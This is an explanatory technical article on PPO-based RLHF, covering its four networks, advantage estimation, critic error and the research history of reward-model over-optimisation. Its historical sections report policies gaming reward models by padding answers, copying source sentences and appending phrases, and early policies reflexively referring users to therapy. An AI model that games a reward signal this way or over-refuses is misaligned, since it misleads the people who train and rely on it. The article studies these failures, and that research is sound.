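# Reward Hacking and Critic Collapse in PPO-Based RLHF

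## The four models and one PPO update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Answering a question helpfully is a different skill from predicting web pages, and RLHF supplies a training signal for it. People compare answers, a separate network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with that network. In the systems that made RLHF well known, the algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for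 simulated robots and Atari games.

Two failures recur in PPO-based RLHF. The language model can find ways to score well without answering well, and the network that PPO uses to forecast the score can forecast badly and push the language model in bad directions. Both failures are hard to follow without knowing which network feeds which, so this section explains that first.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to train InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. PPO came last and ran on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter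 InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. During PPO, however, the reward model's scores replace the contractors' judgments, and most of the comparisons used to train it were of text that the language model wrote before PPO began to change it.

### The four networks

PPO-based RLHF holds four networks in memory at once, each of them usually a large language model or a modified copy of one.

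| Network | Takes in | Puts out | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | the prompt and the response so far | a probability for every possible next token | trained |
| Reference model | the prompt and the policy's response | the probability it would have given each token of that response | frozen |
| Reward model | the prompt and the finished response | one score | frozen |
| Critic (value model) | the prompt and the response so far | at each token, the reward still to be expected | trained |

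The policy is the language model that RLHF is meant to improve, and it is the only one of the four models that generates text. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, used only to measure how far the policy has moved. To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model and replaced the layer that turns its internal state into token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. They built the critic the same way. The reward model scores a finished response once, while the critic makes a forecast at every token of an unfinished response.

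Ouyang and colleagues initialized the policy from a model they had fine-tuned on demonstrations, and the critic from the reward model. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) did the same with 7-billion-parameter models in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, and listed coordinating four networks as one reason RLHF is hard to train and scale. The four models can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and critic for every policy, even the one with 175 billion parameters, partly because training larger reward models was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for the critic.

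### What the reward model learns

The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the response that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparison, in which the difference between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 1, the chance is 73% and the loss drops to 0.31; if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31.

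The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Because the scores have no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues set one before PPO by shifting the reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch fixed this.

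To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups, trained on some groups and tested on the rest. The reward models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for contractors whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6% for the others. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predict a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would. They still get more than a quarter of individual pairs wrong, and PPO cannot distinguish a mistaken high score from a deserved one.

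### From one score to a reward at every token

A response may run to hundreds of tokens (the limit for InstructGPT was about 1,000) and the reward model scores it once, at the end. The KL penalty, by contrast, applies at every token. With $s_t$ for the prompt and the response before token $t$, and $a_t$ for the token itself, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y).$$

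Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $T$ is the last token, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The bracketed term is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere.

Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. The penalty is then 0.02 for a token to which the policy gives 2.7 times the reference model's probability, and 0.05 for one to which it gives 12 times the probability. A token earns a small bonus instead if the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the summed log ratios equal the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. This is never negative, so the policy is penalised on average whenever it differs from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues said the penalty was meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model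 in InstructGPT. It might do so because, as Zheng and colleagues explained, it keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

Engineers have to decide how to handle a response that hits the length limit before it is finished. Reward models are trained on few such fragments, so their scores on them are erratic. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recommends scoring only responses that end with the end-of-text token and giving the others a fixed penalty.

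### The critic and the advantage

PPO is a policy-gradient method. It raises the probability of tokens that turned out well and lowers the probability of tokens that turned out badly, each in proportion to a number, the advantage $A_t$:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The simplest candidate for $A_t$ is the return $G_t$, the sum of all rewards from token $t$ onwards. RLHF seldom discounts later rewards, so the discount factor $\gamma$ in the formulas below is 1. Lambert argues that the score belongs to the whole response, so there is no reason to shrink it for early tokens. But returns are noisy. An easy prompt yields high returns whatever the policy writes, which would make every token in the response look good. Subtracting the critic's value $V(s_t)$ corrects for this. $V(s_t)$ estimates the return the policy can expect from this point,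 including KL penalties, and the advantage measures how much better or worse the actual return was.

How much of the real outcome should go into the comparison, and how much of the critic's later forecasts? Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), turns the choice into a dial. It starts from the one-step error

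$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is the reward at this token plus the change in the critic's forecast. It then adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is the one-step error, which depends heavily on the critic's next forecast. Using the critic's later predictions in place of observed reward is called bootstrapping. At $\lambda = 1$ the later forecasts cancel out and the advantage is $G_t - V(s_t)$. Low values of $\lambda$ expose the gradient to the critic's mistakes, while high values add noise from the randomness of everything the policy wrote afterwards. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

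### One update by hand

Take a response of four tokens with rewards of −0.02, 0, −0.05 and 0.97. At $\beta = 0.02$ the last figure could be a reward-model score of 1.00 less a KL charge of 0.03. Just before each token the critic forecast 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. After the last token the response is over and the value is 0. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

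- Token 4: $\delta = 0.97 + 0 - 0.7 = 0.27$, and the advantage is 0.27.
- Token 3: $\delta = -0.05 + 0.7 - 0.4 = 0.25$, and the advantage is $0.25 + 0.95 \times 0.27 = 0.51$.
- Token 2: $\delta = 0 + 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.20$, and the advantage is $-0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.51 = 0.28$.
- Token 1: $\delta = -0.02 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.08$, and the advantage is $0.08 + 0.95 \times 0.28 = 0.35$.

All four advantages are positive, so PPO will make all four tokens more likely, token 3 most strongly. Token 2 shows how $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO relies on the critic, can reverse the direction of an update. The critic's forecast dropped from 0.6 to 0.4 after the policy wrote token 2, so with $\lambda = 0$ the token's advantage would be −0.20 and PPO would make it less likely. With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage would be 0.32, and PPO would make it more likely.

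If the critic forecasts 0.9 instead of 0.4 before token 3, with the text and rewards unchanged, the one-step error at token 3 becomes $-0.05 + 0.7 - 0.9 = -0.25$, and its advantage falls from 0.51 to 0.01. PPO now barely reinforces token 3, which it would otherwise have reinforced more than any other token. The advantages of tokens 1 and 2 rise slightly, to 0.37 and 0.31.

One response is not enough to determine which forecast was right. A value of 0.4 is correct if the policy would average a return of 0.4 over many continuations from that point. In that case, token 3 improved the expected return, and a critic that outputs 0.9 removes the credit the token should receive. If the true average were 0.9, token 3 did only what was expected, and its advantage should be near zero. The observed return from that point was 0.92, which is closer to 0.9, but a single lucky sample from an average of 0.4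 would look the same.

Suppose 0.4 was right and the critic's estimate is 0.5 too high. At token 3, this error lowers the advantage by 0.5, whichever token the policy writes there. Lambert shows that subtracting the same number for every possible token leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ average to zero under the policy's own probabilities. This part of the error would therefore average out over many samples from the same point. But training rarely samples from the same partial response more than once, so the noise it adds can still do harm.

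At token 2 the effect is much smaller. The inflated forecast raises the advantage by $(1-\lambda) \times 0.5 = 0.025$, and more samples do not remove this error, because the forecast depends on which token was chosen. If the critic consistently overrates a certain kind of half-finished text, PPO will steadily favour tokens that lead there. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes this bias and leaves only the noise. It also changes how strongly the final score affects early tokens, because a reward $k$ tokens ahead has weight $\lambda^k$. In this example that weight is 0.86 for token 1, but it would be below 0.01 at a distance of a hundred tokens, a problem that became prominent in 2025 with long reasoning.

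### The clipped objective and the critic's loss

With the advantages in hand, PPO takes one or more gradient steps on the same batch of responses. Generating text is expensive, so reuse is attractive, but after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the batch. PPO tracks the change with a ratio and limits how much a token can gain from it:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

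The policy in the denominator, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the snapshot that generated the current batch. It is easy to confuse with the reference model, which stays the same for the whole run.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ has its usual value of 0.2 and the snapshot gave token 3 a probability of 0.10. Its advantage is positive, so the gradient pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.12. Above that, the token's term in the objective is flat and contributes no gradient. If updates on other tokens lower the probability to 0.07, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the probability up. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient pushes the probability down until the ratio falls below 0.8, and it keeps doing so if other updates raise the ratio above 1.2.

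Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit on the update, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best variant that used a KL penalty instead. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the result carries over to language models only in part. Lambert points out that many language-model runs take a single gradient step per batch, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping never acts. (Ouyang and colleagues took eight, by splitting each batch of 512 responses into minibatches of 64.) Clipping also limits only the size of each update, not how far the policy moves over a whole run. InstructGPT's 256,000 training responses make 500 batches, and 500 small updates in one direction can take a policy far from its starting point, with only the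 KL penalty to pull it back.

The critic trains on the same batch, with a squared-error loss:

$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s_t) - \hat R_t\big)^2.$$

Zheng and colleagues define the target $\hat R_t$ as the observed return, while Lambert's GAE code uses the advantage plus the old forecast. In the original example, the observed returns are 0.90, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.97, and the GAE targets are 0.85, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.97. Both sets of targets are higher than the critic's forecasts at every token of this response, so the update raises all the forecasts.

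The size of this loss depends on the scale of the rewards, which makes it hard to read on its own. Explained variance corrects for the scale:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)}.$$

If four responses have returns of 0, 0, 1 and 1, a critic that predicts them exactly has an explained variance of 1. Predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.6, and predicting 0.5 every time gives 0. Predictions of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give −1, which is worse than predicting the same value for every response.

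The measure can't detect a constant bias in the forecasts, because adding 10 to every forecast doesn't change the variance of the errors. It also needs a whole batch. Within the four-token response above, the returns range only from 0.90 to 0.97, and the formula gives about −12, which reflects how little the returns vary as much as any fault in the critic.

### How an error travels

In one round of PPO, the policy writes a response to each prompt in the batch. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, the reward model supplies the score, and the critic supplies a forecast at each token. PPO combines these into advantages, uses them to update the policy and the critic, and starts again with new prompts.

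The networks therefore depend on one another in a loop. The critic learns to predict returns that consist mostly of reward-model scores, and PPO uses those predictions to compute the advantages for the policy update. The update changes the text that both the reward model and the critic receive in the next round.

A change in the policy's text affects the critic and the reward model differently. The critic keeps training, so it can adjust to the change, although it always learns from responses written by an earlier version of the policy. The reward model is frozen. If the policy starts producing a kind of text that the contractors never compared, the reward model's scores for that text are guesswork, and nothing in the training loop corrects them. Zheng and colleagues saw this in their own runs when the policy changed too much and its responses fell outside the range of text for which the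 reward model was reliable.

An accurate critic does not prevent reward hacking, because its task is to predict the reward model's score whether or not the response deserves it. If the reward model overrates long answers, an accurate critic will predict high returns for responses that are growing long, and explained variance can stay near 1 while the answers get worse. Even with a flawless reward model, a critic whose predictions are wrong in the same way as the 0.9 above still produces bad advantages for the policy. Reward hacking can occur while the reward curve rises, and the curve can stall for reasons other than a bad critic.

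### What four networks cost in memory

*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, gives the usual method for counting memory per parameter. It assumes the Adam optimiser and mixed precision, which means 16-bit numbers for most of the calculation and 32-bit numbers where small updates would otherwise be lost. Each parameter of a network in training takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this convention. A frozen network needs only its 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter.

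When all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the critic each take 112 GB, and the reference model and the reward model each take 14 GB. The total of 252 GB is more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold, and actual use is higher. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) lists what this total leaves out: activations (the intermediate results that training must keep for the backward pass), temporary buffers, and memory lost to fragmentation. Text generation also needs its own working memory. Zheng and colleagues ran their 7-billion-parameter experiments on machines with eight 80 GB GPUs and still used memory-saving techniques.

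The total assumes that all four networks are the same size, that training updates every weight in the policy and the critic, and that there is only one copy of everything. It counts a gigabyte as a billion bytes. Copies on several GPUs raise the total, and lower precision or a smaller critic reduces it. When the networks are the same size, the critic accounts for 44% of the memory, which is a strong argument for the later methods that do without one. But in InstructGPT's largest configuration, with a 175-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter critic, the same arithmetic gives about 3,260 GB, and the critic accounts for only 3%.

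### Names for the failures

The proxy reward is the score that PPO optimises, here the reward model's output. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for, such as the verdict of people who read the responses afresh. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through features that do not make the response better. Before running PPO, Zheng and colleagues found that their Chinese reward model was vulnerable to this. In the test pairs where the model disagreed most with people, it gave the higher score to a notably longer response, often one with invented facts. A policy trained against such a model can earn reward by padding its responses. In their PPO runs, the policy tended to "cheat the reward model through specific patterns for anomalous higher scores".

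Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Reward hacking overlaps with over-optimisation but can occur without it. For example, a policy may pad its answers a little from early on while the answers improve in other ways. Over-optimisation begins only when the harm outweighs the gain. Finding that point requires a measurement from outside the training loop, as researchers had shown with measured curves by 2022. Zheng and colleagues found that their training loss converged smoothly and the reward climbed, but evaluations by people, and additionally by GPT-4, showed no matching improvement.

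Critic collapse has no standard definition. Here it means that the critic's predictions have stopped tracking expected reward, so its advantages mislead the policy. The "pattern collapse" that Zheng and colleagues describe is a different failure, in which the policy falls into a few fixed ways of writing. A low explained variance is not enough to diagnose critic collapse. A critic with the same output everywhere has an explained variance of 0, yet with $\lambda = 1$ it only makes PPO's gradient noisier. A critic that consistently overrates certain half-written answers can do more damage even if its explained variance is higher. The critic's task also depends on the setting. Much of the research on critics since 2025 comes from mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a rule checks the final answer and there is often no learned reward model and no KL penalty. In those runs every reward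 before the last token is zero, and the critic has only the result of the final check to predict.

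## 2017 to 2022: the first systems and the measurement of over-optimisation

Learning from human comparisons led to reward hacking before anyone applied it to large language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, recall a case from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work, in which a robotic hand learned from people's judgements to look as if it were grasping a ball. Because people had approved of the wrong behaviour, even a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have rewarded it. A reward model can also fail by giving high scores to outputs that people would reject. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic encountered both problems between 2019 and 2022, and by the end of that period they could plot the damage from reward-model error as a curve.

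### Summarisers that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. In the other two, it summarised either news articles or Reddit posts. Contractors saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

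On the style tasks, after 5,000 comparisons, contractors preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Coherence depended heavily on the KL penalty because the contractors judged only style. In one test, where the reward came from a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, a policy trained without the penalty produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

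Choosing the weight of the penalty was awkward. Runs with the same weight but different random seeds ended up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore fixed the distance and let the weight $\beta$ vary:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

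The target was 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for description (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). If the target is 10 and the policy is at 11, the error is 10% and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error is 50%, but the clip reduces it to 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 updates at that rate, which is fast enough for a run of roughly 1,950 batches. The controller regulates how far the policy moves but doesn't measure the quality of the text.

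For the summaries, the team collected 60,000 labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times to keep up with the policy's changing text. The contractors preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying. The policy had mostly learned to copy, which explained the high preference rates. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A baseline that just copied the first three sentences did slightly better with the contractors than the policy did.

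Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the authors checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements that the source supported. For a model fine-tuned on the reference summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copying a sentence was a safe way to get a high ranking. That doesn't fully explain why contractors ranked copied text so far above summaries written by people. The authors suspected that some contractors looked for copied sentences because this was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

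The problem here may have been the contractors' choices rather than the reward model's ability to predict them. On comparisons of four outputs, where random picking gives 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the contractors less than half the time. Live data collection made this hard to notice, because a careless contractor's labels could be used to train the reward model before anyone checked them. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

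In the same project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward in the sentiment task. This would usually have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and presumably the two reversals cancelled out for that term. The text stayed fluent while training rewarded whatever contractors would like least. Because the instructions told contractors to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving every contractor a way to halt a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line. The KL penalty had worked as designed, but it measures distance from ordinary text, which can itself be awful.

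### Human ratings fall as optimisation continues

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They took more care over the labels, collecting comparisons in large batches, giving contractors detailed instructions and answering questions in a shared chat room. Contractors now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The policies were also better, with contractors preferring the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

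Stiennon and colleagues also gave the critic its own network. In the 2019 system, the critic had shared a network with the policy, and updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. In their comparison, separate networks achieved clearly higher reward but used more memory. Separation also let them start the critic from the reward model's weights. InstructGPT did the same, although researchers working on long reasoning found in 2025 that this initialisation could do harm.

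The team then tested how far they could optimise a policy before the reward model stopped being useful. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had contractors compare the output with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the contractors' ratings diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them, so that higher scores went with worse summaries. One policy in this series ended up 250 nats from the reference model, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the final policies used in the rest of the paper.

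This was over-optimisation measured against human judgement, and it is still some of the most direct evidence that the effect is real. But it came from only one reward model, and each additional point on the curve would have required more human comparisons.

Some of the reward models' weaknesses were easy to find by hand. When contractors improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher in about two-thirds of cases, and the larger model did so in a quarter. A policy that learns to add such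 a phrase can raise its score on many prompts without writing better summaries.

The larger reward model was also less accurate on text from the trained policy. It agreed with contractors on about 70% of pairs from the supervised models and 62% of pairs from the trained policy. Contractors agreed with each other less on the trained policy's pairs too (about 60%, with a wide margin of error), so some of the drop must be because those pairs were harder to judge.

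Stiennon and colleagues also used a simpler way to optimise against a reward model, which became important for later measurements. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the original model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. No training takes place, yet the chosen responses follow a different distribution from the original model's, and its KL divergence from the original has a formula:

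$$\text{KL}_{\text{bo}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best of 8 is 1.2 nats from the original model, and best of 512 is 5.2 nats from it. At the same average reward, contractors rated best-of-$n$ and PPO summaries about equally, but the PPO policy was further from the original model.

### What InstructGPT lost and how OpenAI restored it

Training against a reward model can also weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Customers and contractors wrote the prompts for InstructGPT's comparison data, and few of these prompts resembled academic tests. During PPO, the model became worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with training a model to follow instructions.

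OpenAI's remedy was to combine the PPO updates with updates that raised the probability the policy gave to text from its original pretraining data. This greatly reduced the drops in benchmark performance, and contractors liked the answers just as much. OpenAI called the combined method PPO-ptx and used it for its main InstructGPT models.

The KL penalty was already in place and had not been enough to prevent the losses. One likely reason is that the penalty acts only on the responses the policy generates during training, while the pretraining updates act on a much wider range of text. Neither measure corrects the reward model, so a policy that retains its ability in French can still learn to write long answers if the reward model overrates them.

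### Reward and distance at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies and reward models at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001, compared with 0.02 in InstructGPT. Most of their runs stayed below a KL divergence of 100 nats, at which the penalty would be just 0.1. A response that scores 0.1 higher than another has a 52.5% chance of being the one a person prefers, so the penalty hardly influenced training, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

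Across these runs the reward rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues offered an explanation. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount $\epsilon$. The starting policy was never optimised for this reward, so there is no reason for it to sit at a peak, and the reward changes in proportion to $\epsilon$. The KL divergence is zero at the start and cannot go below zero, so the start is the bottom of a bowl, and near the bottom the divergence grows with $\epsilon^2$. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the two constants of proportionality,

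$$r \approx a\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{KL} \approx b\,\epsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{a}{\sqrt{b}}\,\sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

If reward rises linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, the policy should have gained twice as much reward at 16 nats as at 4. The paper suggests that this linear relationship is a sign that most of RLHF stays in the region where the policy changes only a little. It also speculates that the relationship might distinguish training that brings out existing behaviour from training that teaches new skills. Because the reward measured is the proxy reward, the relationship does not show whether the answers were improving.

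"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) tested for over-optimisation in much the same way that researchers use held-out data to test for overfitting in supervised learning. The comparisons were split in half, and a separate reward model was trained on each half. The policy trained against one reward model, while the other only scored its responses. The two models' average scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. When policies trained against small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave their responses poor scores.

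The test needs no new labels, and a gap between the two reward models' scores is real evidence of exploitation. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that there is no exploitation. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers under the same instructions, so both reward models may overrate the same things, and a policy that exploits a shared error will score well with both. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive for this reason. They also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy during training. The policies improved a lot, but the ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

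Early policies were over-optimised for harmlessness but still had room to improve on helpfulness. They told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure. To collect data on harmful behaviour, crowdworkers had picked the *more harmful* of two responses, so the reward model's training data contained plenty of bad answers to sensitive requests but few really good ones. A flat refusal or a referral was therefore enough to reach the top of the harmlessness scores. The team partly fixed the imbalance by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

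They also addressed the lack of good examples directly. Roughly every week they had crowdworkers compare responses from their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. In a controlled experiment, one policy used about 44,000 comparisons from early models and another used the same number drawn equally from early models, best-of-$n$ samples and the newer policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture. But the task kept getting harder, and the final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the early models and 67% of pairs from the newest policies.

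### A reward model in place of people

By 2022 researchers knew that over-optimisation happened and that it was less severe with larger reward models. They could not say how far a policy could be optimised against a given reward model before its outputs got worse, because measuring the decline with human judges was too expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a second reward model in place of the judges.

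"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and called it the gold reward model. The policy generated pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers used 100,000 of these comparisons, with 10% held back for testing, to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, and measured the gold score throughout. The gold model influenced the policy only through the labels used to train the proxies. Because it could easily score any number of responses, the researchers could plot complete curves of the gold score for many proxy models.

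They measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, following Bai and colleagues, and set the average gold score of the starting policy to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty weight.) Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score climbs at first, and $\beta$ describes how much reward-model error lowers it later.

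The authors chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the original data. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy. The authors tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which removes the infinite slope, but the predictions at larger distances were substantially worse.

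### An example with invented coefficients

This example uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in the RL formula. These values are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score, $d(1 - 0.5 \log d)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which here is $0.5 - 0.5\log d$. It reaches zero when $\log d = 1$, so the gold score peaks at $d = 2.72$, a KL of 7.4 nats. The score falls back to its starting value of zero when $\log d = 2$, at $d = 7.39$ and a KL of 54.6 nats. Further training would make the policy worse than when it started, while the proxy reward would probably still be rising.

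Some features of the curve do not depend on the invented numbers. If $x$ is the distance as a multiple of the distance at the peak, the gold score is $x(1 - \log x)$ times the peak score. A run therefore keeps 92% of the peak gain at twice the peak's KL and 61% at four times, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times. Because the curve is so flat near its peak, a team that checks quality with a few human comparisons could easily train well past the peak without noticing.

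With the same coefficients, the best-of-$n$ formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 1$, with a gold score of 0.5. By the KL formula above, this corresponds to choosing among about six responses. The score returns to zero at 4 nats, or about 147 responses. This comparison with PPO only illustrates the formulas, because the fitted coefficients for the two methods differ. But Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it.

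KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing different methods. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the original model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO step starts where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may have no effect on the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, without KL. Early on, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-$n$, but its gold score peaked higher.

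### What changes the coefficients

For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For RL, one value of $\alpha$ could be used for every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the reward models grew. In the invented example, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

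More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training a reward model on the same data four times did not improve the gold score, but using four times as much fresh data clearly did. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand the same amount of optimisation, whether that error was due to model size or data.

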